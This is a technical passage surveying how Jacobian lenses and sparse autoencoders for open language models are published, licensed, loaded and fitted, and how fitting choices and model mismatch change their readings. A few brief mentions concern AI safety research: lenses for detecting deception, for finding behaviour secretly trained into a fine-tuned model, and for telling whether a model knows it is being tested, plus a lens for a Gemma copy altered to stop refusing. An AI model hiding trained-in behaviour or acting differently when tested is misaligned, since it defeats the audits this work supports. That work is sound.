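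Three accounts have each published a repository called jspace-lenses. *jspace lenses* by the user solarkyle contains the five lenses mentioned earlier, including the one for the altered Gemma. A second *jspace lenses* contains the DeepSeek lens, and a third contains the Qwen2.5 lens fitted with random directions and a lens for Llama 3.1 8B. The hub distinguishes them by the account name before the slash, so readers can't tell which one a paper means if it gives only the repository's name.

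Few people seem to publish probes, perhaps because a probe is quick to fit once someone has the labels. Solarkyle's repository includes a similar tool, a small classifier that uses lens readings to estimate whether a model's answer to a trivia question is wrong. Its maker trained it on one Gemma model and tested it on the others, where it gave a wrong answer a higher risk score than a right one 74 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Template lens*, from August 2026, is closer to an ordinary probe. For each word on its two lists, it stores a direction that separates the moments when Qwen3.6-27B is about to output that word from all others. One list has 175 words and is meant for detecting deception.

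Some repositories don't contain a tool. *olmo-3-7b-jlens* is a placeholder for lenses of the later training stages of Olmo 3 and is empty so far, according to its card. Other people can see from the placeholder that someone has started on the fit, which might save them from duplicating it.

### Finding and loading a tool

A developer's suite can have thousands of files, so its publisher has to help users find the right ones. Google provides a landing page without weights that links to one repository per model, and groups the repositories in a hub collection. In the repository for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, the folders are named after the part of the layer that the tool reads. On the card, Google's *Gemma Scope 2* recommends a dictionary of 64,000 or 256,000 features with a medium number of active features for most purposes, and names a person to contact.

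Most users load an autoencoder through SAELens, an open-source library, without handling the files themselves. Decode Research's *SAELens* documents a function, `from_pretrained`, that takes the name of a release and the name of one autoencoder in it. A release might be the residual-stream autoencoders for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, and the second name specifies the autoencoder's layer, dictionary size and number of active features. The library looks up the release in its registry to find the hub repository, then downloads the file and builds the autoencoder. If an autoencoder was trained with SAELens, users can give the repository's name instead of a registered release name, and they can find such autoencoders by searching the hub for the tag `saelens`. Files from other software need a loader, which is code that translates their format, and Decode Research invites people to contribute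 loaders.

The registry also records details that a file may lack. For the large Qwen3.5 model, Decode Research's entry *qwen3.5-27b* lists a repository, the place in the model where each autoencoder reads, and the autoencoder's feature count, 81,920. It gives the place in the notations of two common libraries. Without such an entry, users have to write the code that reads from the model themselves. The sample code on Qwen's card for another autoencoder opens the file, captures the layer's output, multiplies it by the encoder matrix and keeps the 100 largest values.

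Jacobian lenses also have a `from_pretrained` function, but it takes a repository name and a file name, so users must already know where the lens is. No registry like the one in SAELens covers all the lenses on the hub. Neuronpedia's menu shows the lenses it supports, and users find others through search, word of mouth or the model's page.

That last route depends on the `base_model` field. When uploaders fill it in, the hub links the tool's page to the model and adds the tool to the model's family tree. The hub has no category for reading tools, so it files them under another. The page for anicka's *Jacobian lens for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct* lists the lens among 2,673 finetuned models descended from Qwen2.5-7B, so it would be hard to find by browsing that list.

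### Licences

A model's licence doesn't automatically cover a tool fitted to it, and publishers have chosen very different licences. Four tools for Llama 3.1 8B or its instruction-tuned version each have a different one: Meta's transcoders; *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, a single-layer autoencoder from the company Goodfire; EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, which covers parts of two layers; and *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 autoencoders covering all layers.

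| Tool | Model it reads | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (Meta) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | CC-BY-NC-4.0 | No commercial use |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 Community License | Same terms as the model |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices, state changes |

Meta's licence is the strictest for commercial users among these tools, although Meta lets most companies use Llama itself commercially. Qwen also licenses its autoencoder more restrictively than its models. Qwen3 models are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the autoencoder has a custom one, and its card forbids using it to interfere with a model's abilities for non-scientific purposes or to produce several kinds of harmful content. Google DeepMind chose looser terms for its tools than for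 Gemma 2, which has a custom licence. It released both Gemma Scope suites under CC-BY-4.0, which requires only credit.

Jacobian lenses for the same model family can also have different licences. Neuronpedia releases its whole collection, including the lenses for Gemma and Llama models, under the MIT licence. Solarkyle applies the Gemma Terms of Use to Gemma lenses, on the grounds that they derive from Gemma's weights, and uses Apache 2.0 only for the code.

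Neuronpedia and solarkyle can't both be right about what a lens is, unless Neuronpedia means the MIT licence to cover only its own contribution. In favour of solarkyle's view, every number in the file comes from a calculation on the weights, which nobody could do without a copy of the model. Near the end of the model, the matrix also reflects the weights of the few remaining layers quite directly. On the other hand, the file contains none of the weights and can't generate text. It records measurements of the model, as benchmark scores and error rates do, and people publish those without asking the developer. A lens has far more numbers than a benchmark table, but it's not obvious why that should change the answer.

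Autoencoders raise the same question less strongly, because their training starts from random numbers and uses the model only as a source of activations. Google DeepMind's choice doesn't answer it, since a company that owns both the model and the tool can license each as it likes. The answer is clearest for tools that are altered copies of a model. Meng, Guo and Jing (2026) made *SAEVerbalizer-27B* by changing the weights of Gemma 3 27B so that it would describe autoencoder features in words, and they call the result a "Model Derivative" under the Gemma terms. The Gemma-based natural language autoencoder also has the Gemma licence, according to the listing for kitft's *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av* (2026).

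*Miru Tracer Jacobian-Lens Adapters*, a small repository that accepts outside contributions, tries to work around the problem. Contributors must sign a statement dedicating their lenses to the public domain, but only as far as they own the rights. According to the repository's card, the model's licence and the terms of the fitting texts may still apply, so users have to check those too. The question may hardly matter for private research, since anyone using a lens has to accept the model's licence anyway, but it matters more to people who want to redistribute lenses or build a product on them.

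The directions that a tool uses to read a concept can also be used to strengthen or weaken that concept, so publishing reading tools can help people alter a model's behaviour. Goodfire therefore removed toxic features from its autoencoder before release and offered them to safety researchers on request. This protects against some misuse, but it also means that the model may represent a toxic topic even when no feature for it activates in the released autoencoder.

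### File formats and their safety

Anthropic's code saves a lens as a `.pt` file, the usual format for PyTorch, which most researchers use to build neural networks. These files use Python's pickle format, which stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. The instructions can call functions on the user's computer, so loading a malicious file may run an attacker's program before the user sees any of the lens's matrices.

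Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loading mode that accepts only numbers and a few harmless types. Older versions load everything unless the user turns this mode on. The sample code on Qwen's card doesn't specify a loading mode, so its safety depends on the user's PyTorch version. The danger is small when a well-known company publishes the file and larger when an unknown account does, especially if several accounts use the same repository name.

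The safetensors format removes the problem because its files contain nothing to execute. Each file starts with a plain-text description of the matrices' names, shapes and number types, followed by the numbers. *Miru Tracer Jacobian-Lens Adapters* uses this format for its two lenses and requires contributors to use it too. The opening description can also hold notes, which stay with the file when someone copies it, while a model card may not. In *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a repository with several types of lens, a short command reads the model's name and the layers covered from the file without loading any matrix.

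A Jacobian lens file doesn't need pickle, since it contains only matrices and a few settings. The `.pt` format is still used because the reference code saves lenses that way and other programs are built to load it. The maker of the DeepSeek lens notes that its file is interchangeable with those the reference code produces. A safetensors version wouldn't be, unless someone wrote a converter.

Hugging Face also scans uploads for harmful code and marks some files "Safe" in its listings. A lens can pass this scan even if its matrices are wrong or it was fitted to a different model than its card claims. The safetensors format doesn't prevent these errors either.

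### Upkeep

Anthropic describes its *jacobian-lens* code as unmaintained and closed to contributions. It released *headvis*, a tool for viewing attention, in the same way, and accepts reports of security problems in it but doesn't promise to fix them. The lack of maintenance is tolerable for a lens, because a competent programmer could rewrite the code that applies it in an afternoon. More complicated tools depend more on their software. Meta's transcoders need a modified copy of the Circuit Tracer library, because the original didn't support their type when the researchers published them. If that copy stops working with newer versions of PyTorch, the files will still be available but few people will be able to use them.

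The files often go unchanged for years. In mid-2026, Neuronpedia's hub account listed 35 repositories, 32 of which had last changed in August 2024 or earlier. Unchanged files help anyone repeating an old study, as long as current software can still read them. SAELens changed how it loads autoencoders in version 6, and Decode Research wrote a migration guide for existing users.

Other files move or change. The AlignmentResearch Space with the tuned lenses had 26 recorded changes by five contributors. Some of the changes repaired the lenses' configuration files. EleutherAI's repository from November 2025 has only two recorded changes, its creation and one upload, so its history doesn't show which repairs the files include. Neuronpedia's *nla-gemma3-27b-av-FP8* is a compressed copy of a natural language autoencoder for Gemma, and its card gives the original a name that kitft's collection no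 longer uses. The original has probably been renamed, and people who download the copy won't automatically get later corrections to the original.

Model cards also need upkeep. In Google's card for the Gemma 3 4B chat model, an example sentence attributes the files to the 270-million-parameter base model, presumably a leftover from another card in the series. The loading examples for Gemma Scope 2 and for Jacobian lenses don't specify a revision. Solarkyle's card lists the revision of each model at the time of the fit, but its example code loads the latest version of both the model and the lens.

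Publishers who find a mistake have few ways to reach the people it affects. The hub counts downloads only for file layouts it recognises, so the pages of solarkyle's lenses, anicka's lens and the Miru Tracer adapters show "Downloads are not tracked". Goodfire's autoencoder, by comparison, showed 58 downloads in a month. The maker of an untracked lens can replace a faulty file within minutes, but cannot estimate how many people have already drawn conclusions from it.

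## How fitting prompts and settings change what a lens shows

Two people can correctly run the same code on the same model and still publish lenses that give different words for the same activation, because they fitted them on different text. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B on English web text and another on Chinese web text. They applied both to a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. At layer 26, the first lens ranked "London" first and the second ranked the Chinese word for London first. Anyone using these lenses to find out which language the model works in would get different answers from each. Most other settings have much smaller effects in the models tested so far.

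### Anthropic's tests on Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains the widest set of comparisons. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out a concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word, such as Mars in a question about a planet's colour. They checked whether the concept was among the lens's top $k$ words at any layer, and combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first. As a second test, they removed the lens's direction for the concept from the activations and measured how much the model's output distribution changed.

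The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on both measures. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. The differences between versions of the Jacobian lens were smaller than this gap.

The number of fitting texts ranged from 1 to 1,000. Ten were enough to beat the other two lenses, and using 1,000 improved the results modestly. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* reports a similar pattern for GPT-2 medium. The error in the matrix fell with the square root of the number of texts, and the lens had nearly stabilized at 100. But the error at layer 4 was about four times the error at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about sixteen times as many texts to be equally accurate. A single prompt count on a model card is therefore a better guide to the accuracy of the later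 layers than of the early ones. Compute is a good reason for makers to stop at 100 texts. For a nine-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues needed about 11 GPU-hours for 100 texts and estimate about 110 for 1,000.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried restricting the kinds of text in the corpus, leaving out the first few positions of each text, and leaving out positions followed by punctuation or other symbols. None of these changes meaningfully improved the lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a different result for skipping early positions on GPT-2 small, where the correct word's typical rank at early layers improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped.

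The other settings concern which derivatives go into the average. Changing an activation can alter both the information that attention moves and the positions that information comes from. The frozen-attention version holds the positions fixed and counts only the change in information. Of two further versions, one counts only the effect on the current position and the other counts only the effect on later positions. The group also compared the mean with the median, and the final layer with the second-to-last layer as the target. It found that the recipes gave fairly consistent results, though using the mean with the second-to-last layer was slightly better at finding the hidden concepts, and freezing attention could increase the causal effect.

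These results suggest that the method doesn't depend on a lucky choice of settings. They are less useful for comparing two readings. The scores measure how often a lens finds hidden concepts, so two lenses can score equally well and still give different top words for the same activation.

### The target layer

"Default" has two meanings for lens makers because of the second-to-last layer's small advantage. The paper's pseudocode, like its formula, targets the final layer by default, but the group also calls its second-to-last-layer lens for Sonnet 4.5 the default. The card for *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* lists layer 35, the last of the model's 36 layers counting from zero, as "final block, default". The lenses in *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* target layer 30 instead of the last layer, 31, and their maker warns users about this. A card that says only "default settings" could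 mean either layer, so it should give the layer's number and say whether the count starts at zero.

The choice of target for a lens probably matters little in an ordinary model, but it is decisive in looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, from September 2026, studied Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn, which ran a core of four layers sixteen times in this study. It first aimed a lens at the model's final state, as one would for any other model. On Ouro, this lens showed punctuation throughout the first three loops.

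The researchers then fitted four lenses to Ouro, each aimed at the end of a different loop, using the same texts and averaging code. They gave the model a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop, the matching lens showed "boots" and "footwear". In the second, the matching lens showed "Italy", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. A lens aimed at the final state could not show this content, even though it was already there.

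The researchers attribute the failure to Ouro's training, which required a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop therefore converts its content into something close to output words, and the next loop converts it back nonlinearly. An average matrix can't follow these conversions. When the team used a fitted matrix to carry a state from the second loop to the third, the result had a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 with the real state, but "Italy" could no longer be recovered. In an ordinary Qwen model, the similarity over a comparable distance was only 0.19, yet "Italy" could be recovered. So a lens's maker can't tell from overall similarity whether the lens can reach a given target.

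Huginn has no such conversion between passes, but its lenses can read concepts only about two passes before their targets. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens aimed at the fourth pass ranked "Tokyo" first at passes two and three. The lens aimed at the eighth did so at pass seven, and the lens aimed at the twelfth at passes ten and eleven. With only four targets, the number of readable concepts seemed to grow over the passes. The team then fitted a lens for every pass, and the number stayed between 31 and 44 for eleven passes in the middle. The apparent growth came from the uneven distances between the layers and their targets.

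### Estimating the matrix from random directions

The maker of *jspace lenses* used random directions, which save computing time but add error. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) also used random directions, eight of them, with 100 passages from Wikipedia articles. It counted only the effect on the same position, so its lens differs from Anthropic's in definition as well as in precision.

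With $N$ random directions of $d$ signs each, the expected error relative to the size of the matrix is

$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

if all prompts have the same Jacobian, and larger if they differ. For the Qwen2.5-7B file, $d$ is 3,584. If the maker drew 32 new directions for each of the 1,000 prompts, $N$ is 32,000 and the error is the one-third mentioned earlier. The vector that goes into the unembedding then has a cosine similarity of at most about 0.95 with the exact one. Words that stand out clearly should stay at the top, but words further down the list will change places.

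If the maker reused the same 32 directions for every prompt, $N$ is 32 and the error is more than ten times as large as the matrix. Every readout would then be a mixture of the same 32 random vectors. The card doesn't make clear whether the maker reused directions or drew fresh ones. Users can find out by computing the matrix's rank, which would be at most 32 with reused directions and much higher with fresh ones.

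The saving is also smaller than it looks. Using 32 random directions on each of 1,000 prompts takes 32,000 backward passes, which is enough for an exact fit on about nine prompts. On Sonnet 4.5, an exact fit on ten prompts was enough to beat the older lenses. For Olmo 3, matrices fitted on two separate samples of 25 texts had a similarity of 0.987, which suggests an error of about 11 per cent with 25 texts and 19 per cent with nine. If Qwen2.5 behaves like Olmo, an exact fit on nine prompts would give a more accurate matrix than the random directions on 1,000.

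### What the average keeps

The theory by Ostrow and colleagues helps explain why some settings matter more than others. A direction is strong in the averaged matrix if its effect is large, steady across positions and consistent across contexts. The group tested this in October 2026 on two-layer transformers it trained to predict sequences with known hidden states. In one test, the three hidden states differed only in how long they lasted; in another, in how fast they changed; and in a third, in whether another symbol could reverse their meaning. The directions in the lens generally came out in the order the theory predicts. Ostrow and colleagues list the use of toy models as a limitation, so applying the theory to a large model's settings takes some guesswork.

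In theory, passage length could affect what a lens shows. Suppose two directions each start with an effect of 1, but one's effect halves with every token and the other's stays constant. Anthropic's code adds up the effects over later positions, so the fading effect contributes at most 2, however long the passage is. The constant effect contributes about 64 on average in a 128-token passage and about 256 in a 512-token one. Longer passages should therefore favour lasting information, such as the topic of a document, over information about the next few words. This is an inference from the formula, and few effects in a real model are likely to stay constant for hundreds of tokens.

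Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, changed which pairs of positions enter the average. They fitted versions of a lens for Qwen3-8B on the same 200 texts and tested them on Anthropic's six kinds of task. Their main measure is the number of combinations of layer and position at which a hidden concept is among the top ten words. Their second is the number of consecutive final layers that already show the correct next word.

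| Position pairs in the average | Places showing the concept | Layers showing the next word |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 20 per cent | 22.1 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1 per cent | 16.5 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 0.63 |

Keeping only the strongest fifth of the pairs improved the main measure by about 18 per cent, but the gain was uneven, with none on questions that take several steps. Dropping the same-position effects worsened results on both measures, even though the lens is supposed to capture what the model might say later. The differences look larger than those on Sonnet 4.5, but the two groups used different models and scores.

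Another way to change the average is to weight different kinds of activation differently, as the J++-lens does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses lenses to translate the difference between two models' weights into words, in order to find a behaviour secretly trained into one of them. The J++-lens ranked a word for that behaviour higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11 of 12 cases. The new weighting may not explain all of the improvement, because the J++-lens also uses a different backward pass and was fitted on 64 texts instead of 300.

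A much simpler change is to add a multiple of the identity matrix, which moves the lens towards the logit lens. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* reports that this improved next-word prediction at every layer of GPT-2 medium, and that at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 against the logit lens's 0.275. It concludes that practitioners must correct the raw matrix in this way. That seems too strong, because the lens's purpose is not to predict the next word. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at next-word prediction but the best at finding hidden concepts.

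### The fitting texts

The London example comes from the most direct test so far of how the fitting corpus affects a lens. He et al. applied lenses fitted on different languages to the same activations from 80 prompts, at four layers. For Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses had different top words on 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. They also fitted a second lens in each language on 100 new texts. The top words from two lenses in the same language differed on only 1 to 10 per cent of prompts, so chance differences between samples can't explain the gap between languages.

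For Qwen3.5-9B, lenses fitted on English and Chinese text disagreed on 51 to 80 per cent of prompts. English and German lenses also disagreed often, so the disagreement doesn't require a difference in script. Fitting on 300 texts instead of 100 barely changed these rates. Each lens is an average over text in one language, and more text only makes that average more precise.

In many of the disagreements, the two lenses seem to pick different words for the same concept. The researchers broke each word's score into features of the unembedding that related words share, including translations. Where the English and Chinese lenses had different top words, the same feature contributed most to both scores in 44 per cent of cases for Qwen and about 60 per cent for Ministral. Either lens may therefore be fine for a user who wants to know whether the model is representing London. The words are much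 weaker evidence of which language the model reasons in. Gurnee and colleagues found English words in Sonnet 4.5's activations on a Chinese prompt and took them as a sign that the model reasons in English. Fitting the lens on a mostly English corpus could produce the same result, and outsiders can't check this because the corpus is private.

This finding is consistent with Anthropic's report that changing the distribution brought no meaningful improvement, because He and colleagues asked whether the lens gave different words, not whether it got better.

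The theory plausibly explains this. In English texts, a direction for the city should consistently push later positions towards "London", and in Chinese texts towards the Chinese name. Each effect therefore survives averaging over its own corpus. In a mixed corpus, as in the toy model with Paris and France, a slight change in the mix could determine which name comes first.

By the same reasoning, though this is inference, the corpus should matter wherever a direction has different effects in different kinds of text. The word "class", for example, is followed by different text in program code than in a story about a school. Some directions may have effects in chat transcripts that they don't have in encyclopaedia articles, which could matter for lenses fitted on Wikipedia and then applied to chat models. A narrow corpus could also make a lens look clearer, because effects specific to that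 kind of text would no longer cancel out. The corpus should matter least for names and numbers that are written the same way everywhere. He and colleagues included digits and proper nouns of this kind as a check, and the split between scripts did not appear for them.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fitted a lens for Qwen3-8B on an unusual corpus of 24 step-by-step reasoning texts. It counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's readouts, using a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words because the readouts contained both languages. A lens fitted on other texts would probably give different counts. The choice of texts affects the comparisons between models less, because the paper used the same lens for all of them.

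### Which settings matter most

The studies use different models and measures, so the order below is a judgement, especially in the middle.

| Setting | Largest reported effect | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Target in a looped model | Only punctuation in three of four loops | Ouro |
| Language of the texts | Different top word on up to 100 per cent of prompts | Ministral-3-8B |
| Opening positions skipped | Twentyfold change in rank, but no meaningful change on Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-2 small |
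| Position pairs in the average | 15.0 to 22.1 places showing the concept | Qwen3-8B |
| More than ten texts | Modest improvement | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Last or second-to-last layer, mean or median, frozen attention | Small differences | Sonnet 4.5 |

The table omits the use of random directions because the effect given here was calculated rather than tested. Random directions would belong near the top if a maker reused a few dozen of them for every prompt.

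No published test seems to isolate the effect of passage length, of mixing languages, or of fitting on code or chat transcripts instead of ordinary prose. Nearer targets might make the early layers of ordinary models easier to read, but no published test seems to isolate their effect either. No one has tested whether the corpus affects readings that matter for safety. He and colleagues propose varying how often the fitting texts discuss oversight of AI, to see whether this changes the lens's evidence that a model knows someone is testing it.

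## Matching a lens to the exact model

A carefully fitted lens can still give misleading results if someone applies it to the wrong model, and the software may not detect the mismatch. The documented call for loading a lens in *jacobian-lens* doesn't specify a model, and the lens multiplies the vectors of whichever model the user supplies.

A lens's matrices can be multiplied with any vectors of the right length. This requirement rules out few mistakes, because developers tend to choose the same round numbers. Minerva-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B come from three different developers, but all have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the matrices of a lens for one of them fit the other two.

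The output will also consist of real words, since the unembedding and the tokenizer come from the model and not from the lens. Whether the words make sense should depend on the layer. Suppose a user applies a lens for model $A$ to a vector $h_B$ from model $B$. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the lens's matrix is the identity plus the effects of the remaining layers, $J_A = I + E_A$. The readout is then

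$$W_B\,\text{norm}_B(J_A h_B) = W_B\,\text{norm}_B(h_B + E_A h_B)$$

Without the term $E_A h_B$, this would be the logit lens for model $B$. Near the end of the model few layers remain, so $E_A$ is small and the wrong lens gives roughly the same readings as the logit lens, which are good there. Seeing the expected word at a late layer is therefore almost no evidence that the lens matches the model. In the middle layers $E_A$ is large and, if the models are unrelated, mixes $B$'s coordinates meaninglessly. If $B$ is a fine-tuned version of $A$, the mistake is harder to spot, because $E_A$ is approximately right for $B$ at every layer.

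### What has to match

Most models come in a base version, which only continues text, and one or more versions trained further to follow instructions. Their names may differ only by a suffix such as "-it". The card for Neuronpedia's lens collection doesn't give the checkpoint or revision for any lens, so users have to work it out from the folder names and the files beside the lens. Even the right name doesn't always identify the exact version. The fitting script on the card of *jacobian lens* loads the model without specifying a revision, so the lens is fitted to whatever version the hub supplied that day. Many later changes probably affect only the model's card or chat template, but users can't confirm this for a lens without a recorded revision.

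Papers number layers differently. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* counts the embedding, the vector before any layer has run, as layer 0, so its layer 20 is the output of the twentieth block. *Silent Dissent* counts blocks from 0, so its layer 20 is the output of the twenty-first. The number of matrices in a file doesn't always show which convention applies. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, so there are 33 vectors to read at each position, counting the embedding. Its file in one of the *jspace lenses* repositories lists 32 layers, which could be the embedding and the first 31 block outputs, or all 32 block outputs. In the second case, the last matrix should be the identity, apart from estimation error.

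It is easy to apply the final normalisation twice by mistake. In many models it divides the vector by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$. Doing this twice multiplies each coordinate by $g^2$, which changes the ranking of words. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* notes that version 5 of the Transformers library, which most people use to run open models, returns the last vector with the normalisation already applied. The paper's lens targets that normalised vector, so its output goes straight to the unembedding. The lens's matrices have the same shape as those from Anthropic's code but need different code to read them. A similar problem can arise with TransformerLens, a library for studying models, which can merge part of the normalisation into the unembedding when it loads a model. In the documentation for Tuned Lens, the software for tuned lenses,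 this option is turned off because the lens applies the normalisation itself.

The unembedding produces a score for each token ID, and the tokenizer maps each ID to its text. A tokenizer from another model would attach the wrong text to correct scores. Further training can add tokens, such as markers for the start of a chat turn, so the base and chat versions of a model may have different vocabularies.

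Numerical precision matters because many people compress a model's weights to 4 bits each so that it fits on a home graphics card. Solarkyle, who made the *jspace lenses* for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, fitted them on 16-bit models and then repeated some measurements on a 4-bit one. The model card describes this as a check that the lens still works after compression, but gives no figure. The measurements concern how the lens divides its probability between a few rival words and a long tail of unlikely ones, so a lens could give similar measurements on both models and still show different top words. Solarkyle uploaded the raw readings, so others can analyse them.

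### Two lenses for one Gemma model

*Silent Dissent* provides the best measurement of how a mismatch affects results, because it reports results from two Gemma-4-E4B lenses, Neuronpedia's for the base model and the team's own for the instruction-tuned model the agents ran on. The score is the share of cases in which an entity is among the lens's top 100 words, minus the same share for an unrelated entity, averaged over eight late layers. For agents that had given in to a majority, the main effect was 0.237 with the matched lens (95 per cent interval 0.175 to 0.299) and 0.105 with the base-model lens (0.065 to 0.150).

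The effect was less than half as large with the base-model lens, though still clearly above zero. The advantage over the logit lens, which scored about 0.05, shrank by about two-thirds, from 0.19 to about 0.06. A team with only the downloaded file would have reported much weaker results.

However, the two lenses also differ in other ways. The team used its own fitting code, but this is unlikely to matter because it closely matched the reference code. The texts might matter. The team fitted its lens on 100 WikiText passages, and the paper doesn't give Neuronpedia's settings. Neuronpedia used 616 passages for its Gemma 3 4B lens and, according to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, for its Olmo lens too, while ktangri puts the number for the released lenses at 1,000. If Neuronpedia also used hundreds of passages for its Gemma 4 lens, the lens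 that did worse had the advantage of more text.

The team also refitted lenses for two other models, apparently without changing the checkpoint. On Qwen3.5-4B, fitting on dialogue, on mixed text or on 100 WikiText passages changed the readings by about 0.02 or less. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a lens fitted on 100 WikiText passages changed the readings at individual layers by 0.01 to 0.05, and the main effect fell from 0.034 to 0.024. The gap for Gemma is 0.132, so the checkpoint is the most likely cause of most of it. This assumes that changing the texts affects Gemma about as much as it affects Qwen and Llama. A third lens, fitted on the base model with the team's 100 passages, would show how much of the gap comes from the checkpoint.

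The score may also make the mismatch look worse than it is, because a word that falls from rank 90 to rank 110 counts as lost. With the matched lens, Gemma's score was 0.00 when only the top 10 words counted and 0.56 when the top 500 did, so a modest shift could push many of the words past the cut-off. The team also chose the eight layers for their good readings on a separate set of questions. It seems to have used the matched lens for this, which would favour that lens in the comparison.

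### Reading further-trained models with the original's lens

Other evidence suggests that lenses work better than this after a model is trained further. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues applied a tuned lens for LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. The lens did much better than the logit lens and nearly as well as a tuned lens trained on Vicuna itself.

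*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* gives a more complicated picture for the Jacobian lens. It used the base version's lens to read three later versions of Olmo 3 7B: one trained on example answers (SFT), one then trained on preferences between answers (DPO), and the final model. The test cases were 30 steps in written addition where a digit carries over to the next column. In each step, the researchers recorded how highly the lens ranked the number that came next at two positions, just before the text states the carried digit and just before it states the result. They converted the lens's output into words twice, once with each version's own normalisation and unembedding and once with the base model's. The table gives the median ranks at layer 23.

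| Version | Carried digit, own unembedding | Carried digit, base unembedding | Result, own unembedding | Result, base unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Final | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The lens worked well on all three later versions with the base model's unembedding. With the final version's own unembedding, the carried digit typically ranked about halfway down Olmo's vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, no better than a random guess. Surprisingly, this swap mattered a lot for the carried digit but little for the result, and the paper doesn't explain why. The researchers chose the 30 cases because they seemed especially important to the calculation, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

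This result matters to users because *jacobian-lens* takes the unembedding from whichever model the user loads. Someone who applies a base lens to a chat model in the documented way therefore pairs the lens with the chat model's unembedding, the combination that did badly on Olmo. The team probably used the same combination on Gemma, which may have contributed to the base lens's low score there.

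A mismatch doesn't explain every odd reading, though. Just before the result of 6 + 8 + 1, the lens gave 14 a higher probability than 15 for all the later versions and for the base model it had been fitted on. The lens seems to have picked up the subtotal from before the carried 1 was added.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also uses the original Qwen3-8B's lens to read versions of the model that the researchers had trained to accept false statements. If words such as "false" and "wrong" appear less often in the readings, the model may have stopped treating the statements as false, or training may have moved the signal to directions that the old lens can't read.

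The study has a useful control for this: some versions of the model were trained on documents that presented one false fact as true. Through the same lens, such a version still showed words like "false" for other false facts, but not for the one it had learned, so this kind of training doesn't stop the lens from working. The evidence is weaker for the study's main model, which accepts any fact that appears inside a special tag in the prompt. When the same kind of statement appeared outside the tag, the readings contained fewer of these words than the original model's did. That drop could be a real effect of training or a sign that the lens no longer fits well. Fitting a lens on the trained model would help to distinguish the two.

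Solarkyle fitted separate lenses for Gemma 4 12B and for an altered copy that no longer refuses requests, using 75 WikiText prompts and the same 16-bit format for each. Anyone can compare the two lenses' matrices, without running either model, to see how much the alteration changed the lens.

### When to share a lens and when to refit

A shared lens is the right choice for studying how related models differ, because with separate lenses a difference in readings could come from the lenses or from the activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* takes both the lens and the unembedding from the base model when it looks for secretly trained behaviour. Fine-tuning then can't affect how the resulting changes are translated into words, and an auditor needs only one lens for any number of models derived from the same base. The Olmo results show why the unembedding should be shared too.

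A lens fitted on the exact model is better for claims about that model alone, especially claims that a concept is absent. On Gemma, the mismatched lens missed part of an effect. The part it did detect was probably real, because random errors should have affected the unrelated entity just as much. A positive result from a base-model lens is therefore fairly safe, but a weak or missing result may only mean that the lens no longer fits. The main risk with positive results is that further training may have given a direction a new use, while the base-model lens would still translate it into the old word.

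Separately trained models can't share a lens, because their coordinates are unrelated. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compares three such models by fitting separate lens matrices for each, using the same prompts and the same fitting code. Differences between the models can then still come from the lenses, but not from the choice of texts or settings.

According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each sparse autoencoder for a base Gemma 3 model has a separate counterpart that the company trained further on the chat model. The maker of a Jacobian lens has to start from scratch for the chat model, because continuing the base model's fit would leave that model's Jacobians in the average. The maker of *olmo-3-7b-jlens* plans separate lenses for the SFT and final versions of Olmo 3 7B. Researchers could then repeat the test with carried digits to see how much of the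 problem comes from the mismatch.

### Checks that software can make

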